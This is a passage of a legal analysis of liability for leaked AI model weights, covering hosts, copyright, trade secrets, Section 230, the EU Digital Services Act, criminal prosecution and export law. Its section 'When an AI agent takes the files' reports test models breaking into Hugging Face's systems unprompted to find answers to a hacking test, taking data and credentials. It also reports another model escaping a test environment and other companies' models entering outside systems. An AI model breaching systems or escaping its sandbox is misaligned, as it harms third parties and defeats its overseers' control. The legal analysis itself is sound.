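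Ochoa similarly criticises the majority for relying on cases about products such as video recorders, whose makers have no further contact with buyers, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can end it. Congress also treated hosts differently from access providers when it wrote the safe harbours, because a host stores material that it can take down.

Trial judges have started to look for limits to the decision. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two cases that matter for model hosts. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. Six days after the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal judge in California let the claims go ahead, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement and Twitter had allegedly done nothing. In *Nazemian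 v. NVIDIA*, authors sued Nvidia over scripts it had allegedly given customers for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia argued that its AI toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the scripts separately from the toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.

Both judges decided only whether the cases could continue, and had to assume that the facts the plaintiffs alleged were true. The Twitter ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement about insufficient action, so an appeals court may not follow it. The Nvidia ruling has a firmer basis. Under it, a host that built a special tool for downloading a leaked model could not defend the tool by pointing to everything else on the site.

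Even a developer that won might not get much money. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The music companies could claim for 10,017 works, but a leaked model would probably count as one. A developer that hasn't registered the model before the infringement begins generally can't claim these fixed sums. It would have to prove the losses this particular host caused, which is difficult if the same files were already available as a torrent.

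The ruling probably hasn't made the safe harbour obsolete for hosts, though Sotomayor warned that it had for internet providers. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most service providers will keep following the DMCA's requirements for extra protection. This seems right, because removing a file takes almost no effort, vicarious liability remains a risk and the big hosts also operate in countries with stricter laws. But a host that wants to keep a leaked model online, for example because its owners believe all models should be free, now has a better chance of avoiding liability.

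### After a credible notice: trade secrets

Trade secret law looks more promising for the developer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats a host like anyone else who receives a stolen secret. The host is liable for disclosing the secret if it knew or had reason to know at the time that its source had obtained the secret improperly or had a duty to keep it.

Because of the words "at the time", a host isn't liable for downloads that happened before it had reason to suspect the files were stolen. Once the developer sends a notice with matching hashes and a signed account of the theft, it can argue that every further download is a new disclosure by a host that knows where the files came from.

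The host could argue that its users disclosed the weights and its servers only followed their instructions. It could also argue that the weights were no longer secret, which becomes more convincing the longer the files stay up. It may not need either argument, because it can probably get the case dismissed under Section 230.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. Weights are information, the uploader provided them, and a claim that the host disclosed them treats it as their publisher. Section 230 therefore protects the host unless an exception applies.

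Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". This exception might help the developer, because lawyers ordinarily regard trade secrets as intellectual property. But Congress included a clause in the 2016 Act stating that the Act is not a law pertaining to intellectual property for the purposes of any other Act of Congress. Section 230 belongs to another Act, and the clause uses nearly the same words as the exception, so it is difficult to read the exception as covering federal trade secret claims. A federal judge in Massachusetts reached this conclusion in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a case about reviews on a jobs website.

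The developer could sue under state trade secret law instead, since the clause applies only to the federal Act. Whether this works depends on where it sues:

- **California.** In the *CCBill* case, the Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. Section 230 would therefore block a state claim against GitHub in the federal courts there.
- **Pennsylvania and New Jersey.** The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), when a newsreader sued over adverts that used her photograph. It held that the exception includes state laws. A state trade secret claim would have a good chance of avoiding Section 230 in this circuit.
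- **New York.** The federal appeals court for the region doesn't appear to have decided the question, but a trial judge read the exception broadly in *Atlantic Recording v. Project Playlist* (2009). New York has no trade secret statute, so a developer suing Hugging Face there under state law would rely on rules that judges have developed.

Hosts are therefore best protected against the strongest right a developer has in its weights. Section 230 doesn't block a copyright claim, because copyright is federal intellectual property law, but the developer may not have a copyright in the weights.

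Section 230 protects a host only for what other people post, so it wouldn't cover a leaked model that Hugging Face's own staff converted to a smaller format and published. Running a leaked model on its own servers for paying customers is also riskier for a host than storing it, because the developer could sue over the host's use of the trade secret as well as its disclosure. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, though a prosecutor would have to prove much more than that the host was slow to act.

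### After a court order

If a judge has found that an uploader stole the weights, the host can't easily claim it had no reason to believe the developer. A default judgment is weaker evidence, because nobody challenged the developer's account.

If the order binds the host, the host must obey it, even if the safe harbour applies or the host believes the judge was wrong. The host can challenge the order only by appealing or asking the judge to change it.

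Section 230 can prevent a court from ordering a host to remove content. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over a former client's Yelp reviews, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to remove them even though it wasn't a party. A divided California Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp. Three of the four justices in the majority reasoned that the order treated Yelp as the publisher of someone else's words. GitHub could make the same argument against a removal order based on trade secrets.

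A copyright order under section 512(j) doesn't have this problem. But after *Cox*, a host may object that it has not infringed any copyright, and that the judge therefore has no wrong to prevent.

Most established hosts will never raise these arguments about stolen files, because they have little to gain from contesting a court order on behalf of an anonymous uploader. The arguments matter when a host sympathises with the uploader or thinks the order also covers lawful material.

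### The Digital Services Act

The European Union applies the same rules to hosts whichever law the files violate. The Digital Services Act covers services offered to people in the EU, including those of American companies. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, which covers both copyright and trade secret violations. A developer therefore avoids the problem it faces in the United States, where its best claim is blocked.

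Three articles matter most:

- **Article 6** frees a host from liability for users' files if it has no actual knowledge that they are illegal. Against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it must act quickly to remove the files or block access to them.
- **Article 8** forbids EU countries to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity.
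- **Article 16** requires every host to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A complete notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, names the sender and their email address, and confirms that the sender believes in good faith that it is accurate. The host must decide carefully and without bias, and tell the sender the result without undue delay.

Under Article 16, a notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This is a problem for a developer that claims copyright in its weights, because specialists disagree about whether such a copyright exists. A trade secret notice is easier to assess if it comes with matching hashes, evidence of the theft and a good reason to think few people have the files. Once thousands of people have them, the host would have to judge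 whether the weights are still secret, and could reasonably say that this requires a detailed legal examination.

A host that loses the protection of Article 6 isn't automatically liable. As in the United States, the developer still needs a claim, in this case under national law. But the EU has no equivalent of the *Cox* ruling, and no Section 230 to block a claim under its Trade Secrets Directive. National regulators can also fine a host up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its duties under the Act, for example by having no working system for notices.

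Article 6 also leaves European courts free to order a host to end or prevent an infringement. Article 8's ban on general monitoring limits such orders but still allows fairly broad ones. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered the same ban in an older law and held that a court could order Facebook to remove posts identical to an unlawful one, and also posts with essentially the same content, provided that Facebook didn't have to assess them for itself. An order to block every file with a given hash should easily pass this test. An order to find every fine-tuned version probably wouldn't, because somebody would have to test each suspect model and interpret the results.

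### Hugging Face's policy, practice and owner

In most cases, a host's own rules will decide what happens long before a court does. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) looked at how the company applies this rule.

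In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety training removed. Many are ordinary models that no longer refuse requests, and the policy doesn't clearly ban them. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". It left up the same user's other unrestricted models, including another version of GLM-5.3. It also left up other people's models that were openly marketed for attacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

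According to the same article, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

Hugging Face will sometimes remove a dangerous model, but nobody outside the company can predict which. It could also decide that its ban on malicious models doesn't cover a leaked frontier model, because a general-purpose model may be very good at hacking without anyone having designed it for that. A developer is safer complaining that the files are stolen, because that complaint relies on the separate rule against misappropriating other people's rights and doesn't require the company to judge what the model is for.

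Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and promised that it would remain open to every model builder. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

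In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal had not closed by early December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the target date was unchanged and that regulators still had to approve the purchase.

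The sale would not change the legal tests, and a parent company isn't normally liable for what its subsidiary does. But the sale could change how Hugging Face behaves. The leading developers are among Nvidia's biggest customers, so Nvidia would have a commercial reason to help one whose weights had leaked. It would also have far more to lose than Hugging Face does now from a lawsuit or from angering a government. However, Nvidia has promised to keep the platform independent and open, and critics would watch for removals that seemed to favour its customers.

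### Should hosts have stricter duties?

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argues that model hosts are unusually hard to regulate for two reasons. First, models can contain memorised content, so a host may be storing unlawful material that nobody can see by opening the file. Second, models are tools. A harmful video upsets the people who watch it, but someone can connect a harmful model to an automated system and produce spam or abuse without limit. The same model may also be useful for research.

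In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model called GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of 4chan. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, then put it on Hugging Face. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but said it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let anyone try it with a click. Staff later blocked it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case.

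Gorwa and Veale concluded that model hosts were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", because neither the main platform laws nor the main AI laws dealt with them properly. The gap is smaller for leaked weights, which are unlawful because of how the uploader got them. A host can therefore act without deciding whether the model does more harm than good, whereas the controversy over GPT-4chan was about what the model said and what people might do with it.

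The case for stricter duties has become stronger since *Cox*, because an American host now has less to fear from ignoring a notice. The developer's copyright and trade secret claims were also never meant to protect the people most at risk from a dangerous model, who are not part of the dispute. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point about models without safeguards. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making such models available to everyone.

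The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define how much knowledge or help makes a provider liable, or make some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory. Congress could also repeal the 2016 clause that lets Section 230 protect platforms from federal trade secret claims. Repeal would help developers, but it would also let companies threaten websites over leaked memos and emails, as Diebold did with copyright claims in 2003.

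The objections to making hosts liable are also serious. If a law required staff to spend one hour checking each of Hugging Face's 3 million models, the work would take about 1,500 people a year, and users would upload many more models in the meantime. Hosts facing large penalties would also delete anything doubtful. Even without a new law, GitHub mistakenly disabled thousands of lawful repositories because of the Claude Code notice. Small hosts might close, and users who wanted the leaked files would move to torrents. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

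These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty that applies after a developer has proved ownership than against a duty to judge which models are dangerous. Lawmakers could require hosts to remove a file within a day if the developer supplies its hash and swears that the file is stolen, to block exact copies from then on, and to keep the uploader's records for a few weeks. Hugging Face already calculates hashes for large files, so comparing them with a list would add very little expense. The uploader would need a quick way to object, and developers that lied would have to pay for the damage.

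Such a law would mainly slow the spread in the first day or two, when few copies exist and the weights may still be a trade secret. It would not stop people from sharing altered copies or using torrents.

### What a host risks at each stage

| Claim | Before the host knows | After a credible notice | After a court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright: contributing to users' infringement | No liability | Safe harbour if it removes the files promptly; if not, liability is unlikely after *Cox* unless it encouraged infringement or built a tool for it | Contempt if the order binds the host and it disobeys |
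| US copyright: vicarious liability | Normally protected by the safe harbour | Possible if it ignores the notice, profits directly and could stop the infringement | Contempt if the order binds the host and it disobeys |
| Federal trade secret law | No liability without reason to know | Section 230 probably blocks a claim over users' uploads | Section 230 probably blocks an order against the host |
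| State trade secret law | No liability without reason to know | Blocked in federal courts in California; possible in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and perhaps New York | Depends on the same split; contempt if a valid order binds the host |
| EU copyright or trade secret claim | No liability for damages unless the illegality was apparent; no general duty to monitor | Possible if the illegality was clear without detailed legal examination and the host didn't act quickly | Penalties under national law if it disobeys; the order can cover identical copies |

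## Prosecuting those who took or spread the files

A developer can sue a leaker, but only a government prosecution can lead to prison. The threat of prison matters most for people with too little money to fear a lawsuit, such as hobbyists or junior employees. In the United States, the developer normally reports the theft to the FBI, and prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. A trial doesn't have to expose more secrets, because the judge can keep trade secrets in the evidence confidential.

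No American court appears to have convicted anyone of stealing the weights of an advanced AI model, so prosecutors would have to use general laws against hacking and theft. The table gives the maximum prison term for each count on a first offence. CFAA is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

| Federal crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Whom it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
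| Unauthorised access: CFAA, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer, or a closed part of one, without permission and obtained information | 1 year, or 5 if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the aim was profit or another crime | Outside thief; insider who opened files that were off limits |
| Computer damage: CFAA, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5) | The defendant sent code intending to cause damage, or broke in and recklessly caused it | 10 years if intended and 5 if reckless, where the harm is serious | Outside thief who also deletes or alters data |
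| Trade secret theft: 18 U.S.C. 1832 | The defendant knowingly took, passed on or received a stolen trade secret, meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed | 10 years | Outside thief, insider, buyer and perhaps uploader |
| Economic espionage: 18 U.S.C. 1831 | The defendant knowingly took, passed on or received a stolen trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent it controls | 15 years | Spies and people who steal for them |
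| Transport of stolen property: 18 U.S.C. 2314 | The defendant moved goods worth at least $5,000 across a state or national border, knowing that they were stolen | 10 years | Someone who carries off a physical drive |

### The break-in and the sharing

The CFAA covers practically every computer connected to the internet, so an outsider who copies weights from a developer's private server clearly breaks it. The penalty is modest for the theft of something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. The heavier sentences for computer damage require harm to data or systems, and copying a file doesn't alter the original.

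Employees are harder to charge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because the test is whether someone may open a particular file or database, not why they open it.

An engineer who is allowed to read the weights and copies them for a rival has, like the sergeant, not broken the hacking law, but one who borrows a colleague's login to reach them can be charged. If a developer lets only a few people open its weights, prosecutors can therefore bring a hacking charge against any other employee who gets in and takes them. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put files off limits or a technical barrier is needed, so the developer should use both.

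The CFAA seldom covers people who share the files later, because they don't have to break into anything. Someone who downloads leaked weights from Hugging Face has entered only Hugging Face's computers, which are open to the public, and the uploader used their own account. But a person who helped plan the break-in can be guilty of conspiracy, and one who threatens to publish the weights unless the developer pays can get five years for extortion. The Act also punishes passing on classified information obtained by hacking, which could matter if the government ever classified a model.

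Prosecutors charged the journalist Barrett Brown with identity fraud offences for copying a link to stolen data, including credit card numbers, from one chat room to another. They dropped those charges in 2014, but he went to prison for other crimes.

### Trade secret charges

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (sections 1831 and 1832) fills much of this gap. It applies regardless of how the defendant got the secret, so it covers insiders with valid access as well as people who knowingly receive stolen secrets. A court can fine a company convicted of ordinary trade secret theft up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided, so the fine for using a stolen frontier model could exceed a billion dollars.

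An employee is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. The immunity would protect someone who showed officials that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, but not someone who posted the model online to make the same point.

An uploader who took no part in the theft is difficult to prosecute, because prosecutors have to prove that the uploader knew the files were stolen and meant someone other than the developer to benefit economically. Someone who posts weights out of mischief or principle may not expect anyone to profit. Prosecutors could argue that everyone who downloads the model benefits economically by getting for free what the developer's customers pay for. That reading of the statute is plausible, but no court appears to have applied it to a free leak.

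As in a civil case, the weights must also still be secret. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this requirement by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, since a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Hsu* (1998) that those charges don't require a real secret. They would still struggle to prosecute an uploader who knew that thousands of people already had the files. An ordinary downloader who wants to try the model is an even less likely target.

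Criminal copyright law covers people who share files for free, and the maximum sentence for a first offence without a profit motive is three years. But the infringement must be wilful. Just Security explains that most crimes require only that defendants know the facts that make their conduct criminal, whereas a wilful offender also knows that the conduct is unlawful. An uploader who believed that nobody can own copyright in weights could therefore argue that they did not act wilfully, and several legal scholars share that view of copyright.

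### Why copied code was not stolen goods

Sergey Aleynikov wrote trading software for the bank Goldman Sachs. On his last day in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its source code to a server in Germany. Prosecutors charged him with hacking, trade secret theft and transporting stolen property. The trial judge dismissed the hacking charge because Goldman had given him access to the code. The Supreme Court took roughly the same view in *Van Buren* 11 years later. A jury convicted him on the other two charges, and the judge sentenced him to just over eight years in prison.

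A federal appeals court in New York threw out both convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The stolen property law applies to "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money", and the court held that code sent over the internet is none of these. Aleynikov had taken no physical object from Goldman Sachs, which still had its code. The court held that it made no difference that he later stored his copy on a physical device.

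The same reasoning should apply to weights that a thief sends over a network, but it would not help a thief who took a drive. A year later, the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a trader who had printed his bank's code and carried the paper home. An employee could similarly take a model by walking out with one of the developer's drives.

Aleynikov's trade secret conviction was overturned because section 1832 then covered only secrets relating to products made for or placed in commerce, and Goldman never meant to sell its trading system. In December 2012, Congress extended the section to products and services that a company uses, or intends to use, in commerce. It now easily covers a model that a developer runs on its own servers for paying customers, and it probably covers an unreleased research model if the developer plans to build a product on it.

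New York State then prosecuted Aleynikov under a law against copying secret scientific material. Its highest court upheld his conviction in 2018 because the copy physically existed on the German server's hard drive. State law can therefore sometimes cover a theft that federal law does not.

### The Linwei Ding case

The most important prosecution over AI secrets so far concerned hardware and software for training models, not weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology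 officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* charged him under both sections of the Economic Espionage Act, with one count of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

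In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, the judge overturned the economic espionage convictions and acquitted Ding of those charges. Nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the Chinese government or that he meant to give it the secrets. The evidence showed only that by late 2023 he hoped "to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

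The dates were decisive because Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, while the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December, after forming those plans, but prosecutors hadn't presented that download to the jury as a theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors in a weights case should therefore charge each copy separately and match it to evidence of the defendant's intent at the time.

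The government doesn't have to show that a foreign state ordered the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria rejected that requirement before the trial. An economic espionage charge requires much more than a link to China, but it can succeed. In 2024 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld an engineer's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, though each theft count carried up to ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports a $25,000 fine, but either fine is very small compared with the value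 of the technology.

Other trade secret thieves have gone to prison for longer than Ding. Chenguang Gong, who stole designs for detecting missile launches, got 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. This may help to explain his short sentence, but it would not help someone who had put a model on the internet.

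Both sides are appealing. In October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions can hurt a foreign company that a court can't reach, and the government can impose them without a jury verdict.

The government also used sanctions in a case that more closely resembles the theft of a dangerous model. From 2022 to 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight secret tools that exploit unpatched software flaws. Like leaked weights, the tools were files that a buyer could use at once. Williams pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2025. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) imposed sanctions in the case on a Russian broker that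 advertises such tools to customers including the Russian government.

Foreign companies are much harder to prosecute than insiders who live in the United States. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Walter Liew, a California businessman convicted over the same technology, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014. Extradition is a further problem when suspects are abroad.

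### The British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also focuses on the break-in. Section 1 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to gain access that you know is unauthorised, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Section 2 raises the maximum to five years if the intruder meant to commit another serious offence. Under section 3, someone who commits an unauthorised act faces up to ten years if they intended to impair a computer or were reckless about whether they would.

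British courts have also ruled on access by insiders. In *DPP v. Bignell* (1997), two police officers who had used the police computer for private reasons escaped conviction under section 1. The House of Lords was stricter in *Allison* (1999), where an American Express employee had opened customer accounts that weren't assigned to her. It held that permission to see some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. An engineer cleared for one model would therefore have no defence for opening another, which is close to the American position after *Van Buren*.

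Britain has no general crime of trade secret theft. In *Oxford v. Moss* (1979), a student who obtained an exam paper in advance was not guilty of stealing the information in it, because information does not count as property under the law of theft. Someone who merely reposts leaked weights in Britain therefore faces less risk of prosecution than someone who does so in the United States. Under the National Security Act 2023, however, obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison.

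### When an AI agent takes the files

All these crimes depend on what a person knew or intended. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems and took data, apparently without anyone telling them to. They were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. The models reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted by The CyberWire. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) describes the download of private code and data, some of which then appeared in public. If an agent copied a developer's weights in the same way, prosecutors would have to prove a person's knowledge or intent when no one had told the agent to take them.

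A model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had the intent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. But choosing to run a risky test is different from intending to enter another company's computers.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes cases by what the user told the agent to do. If the user ordered a break-in, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the instructions were vague, guilt may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. If the agent did something nobody expected, a conviction is unlikely. The OpenAI case seems to fall between the last two, because nobody chose Hugging Face as a target but the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack.

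Prosecutors might try a recklessness theory. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA if it switched off safeguards and left a capable model connected to outside networks. But the provision they quote requires the defendant to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, *recklessly* cause damage, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. Prosecutors would also have to show damage beyond the copying itself.

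Cohen and her colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he hadn't meant to crash anything. But Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers, and his mistake was about how fast it would spread. If OpenAI's staff didn't intend the models to enter anyone else's systems, the case doesn't support Cohen and her colleagues' argument much.

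Prosecutors may have a better argument in wilful blindness. Courts can treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub. If the staff running the July test already knew about that escape, they would find it harder to say that nobody expected one. But failing to watch a model closely is usually carelessness, and prosecutors would need evidence that someone chose not to look.

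Intent could also arise after the intrusion. OpenAI staff found evidence of it in their logs on the weekend of 18 July, and the company contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, according to Fortune (2026). From then on, anyone at OpenAI who used the data would have known where it came from, though nothing suggests that anyone did use it. Such knowledge would matter a great deal in a case against a developer that found a rival's weights in its agent's files and kept them.

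Other companies now have less excuse. Days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it. That is sensible, but a record listing a break-in as a likely outcome would be strong evidence for prosecutors if the company went ahead without adequate precautions.

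British law has the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires intent, and asks whether recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm should be a crime. Section 3 mentions recklessness, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. A new offence would make sense if it applied only to people who ignored a serious and obvious risk. A broader one could punish researchers for honest mistakes when testing how dangerous a model is.

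Victims have an easier route through the civil courts. A claim under the CFAA requires the same intent as a prosecution, but a negligence claim does not. Alston & Bird adds that a recent California law stops defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability just because an AI system acted autonomously. Hugging Face has shown little interest in legal action. Delangue, its chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His belief does not give OpenAI a legal defence, but prosecutors prefer a victim who wants a conviction.

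Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before it knew who was responsible. In June, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, though the order did not change what prosecutors have to prove. Prosecutors do not appear to have filed criminal charges over the intrusion by early December.

State officials have been more active. According to Whitford's *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (2026), fifteen Republican attorneys general began an inquiry in the summer. Alabama then opened its own investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena. That investigation concerns consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Alabama may therefore not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

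California also served a subpoena, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). Baker (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served one too, a year after its justice department approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Members of both houses of Congress also wrote to OpenAI asking for answers.

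## Using export law against a leak

Export law lets the US government act against a leak without relying on the developer's rights in the model. Prosecutors don't have to show that the weights are still a trade secret or that copyright covers them. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, especially those that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them.

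The EAR are hard to use against a leak because they generally don't cover published files and their control list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026.

### When putting a file online is an export

An uploader breaks the export rules only if the EAR cover the file, the upload counts as an export, and that export needs a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world. The main exceptions are published material and information that doesn't meet the definition of "technology", which is, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights fit this definition awkwardly because it isn't obvious what the other item is. They might instead count as software, but a defendant could use Paradis's argument that weights are data and the instructions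 are in the program that runs them. BIS has treated weights as technology, and no court appears to have decided whether that was right.

An export is any transmission out of the United States. Uploading weights to a server in Germany is an export, and so is carrying them out of the country on a plane. A "deemed export" happens inside the country, when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person (broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident). Letting that person inspect the material counts as a release if the inspection reveals the technology. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

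A foreign thief can also make a deemed export to themselves. Anyone who uses a password to release controlled technology to themselves needs the same permission that someone else would need to send it to them. Anyone who passes on a password also needs permission if they know that doing so will lead to an unauthorised release.

Posting a file on an American server is harder to classify. Sending technology from one American to another inside the country is not an export, but a public server also lets people abroad download the file. For encryption software, the EAR expressly treat making a file available to people abroad as an export, unless the poster takes precautions such as checking the addresses of the computers requesting it. The EAR have no equivalent provision for other files. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains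 that BIS has long taken the same view of software in general, so it would probably treat a public upload of weights as an export.

Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if strong encryption protects it all the way to the recipient, no third party gets the key, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer can therefore keep encrypted backups in Europe without a licence. The exception doesn't cover an uploader who posts an encrypted archive and shares the password on a forum, because strangers then have the key.

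Even when a transfer is clearly an export, it often needs no licence. *Part 736*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), bases the requirement on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and what else the exporter is doing to help. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and calls everything else EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most buyers in most countries without a licence, but they need one for embargoed destinations such as Cuba, for organisations that BIS has restricted, and for certain uses, including foreign military intelligence.

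### Can a thief publish a model?

Material stops being subject to the EAR when it is "published". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines this as unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and gives posting on a public website as one example. This is why companies can release open models worldwide without an export licence.

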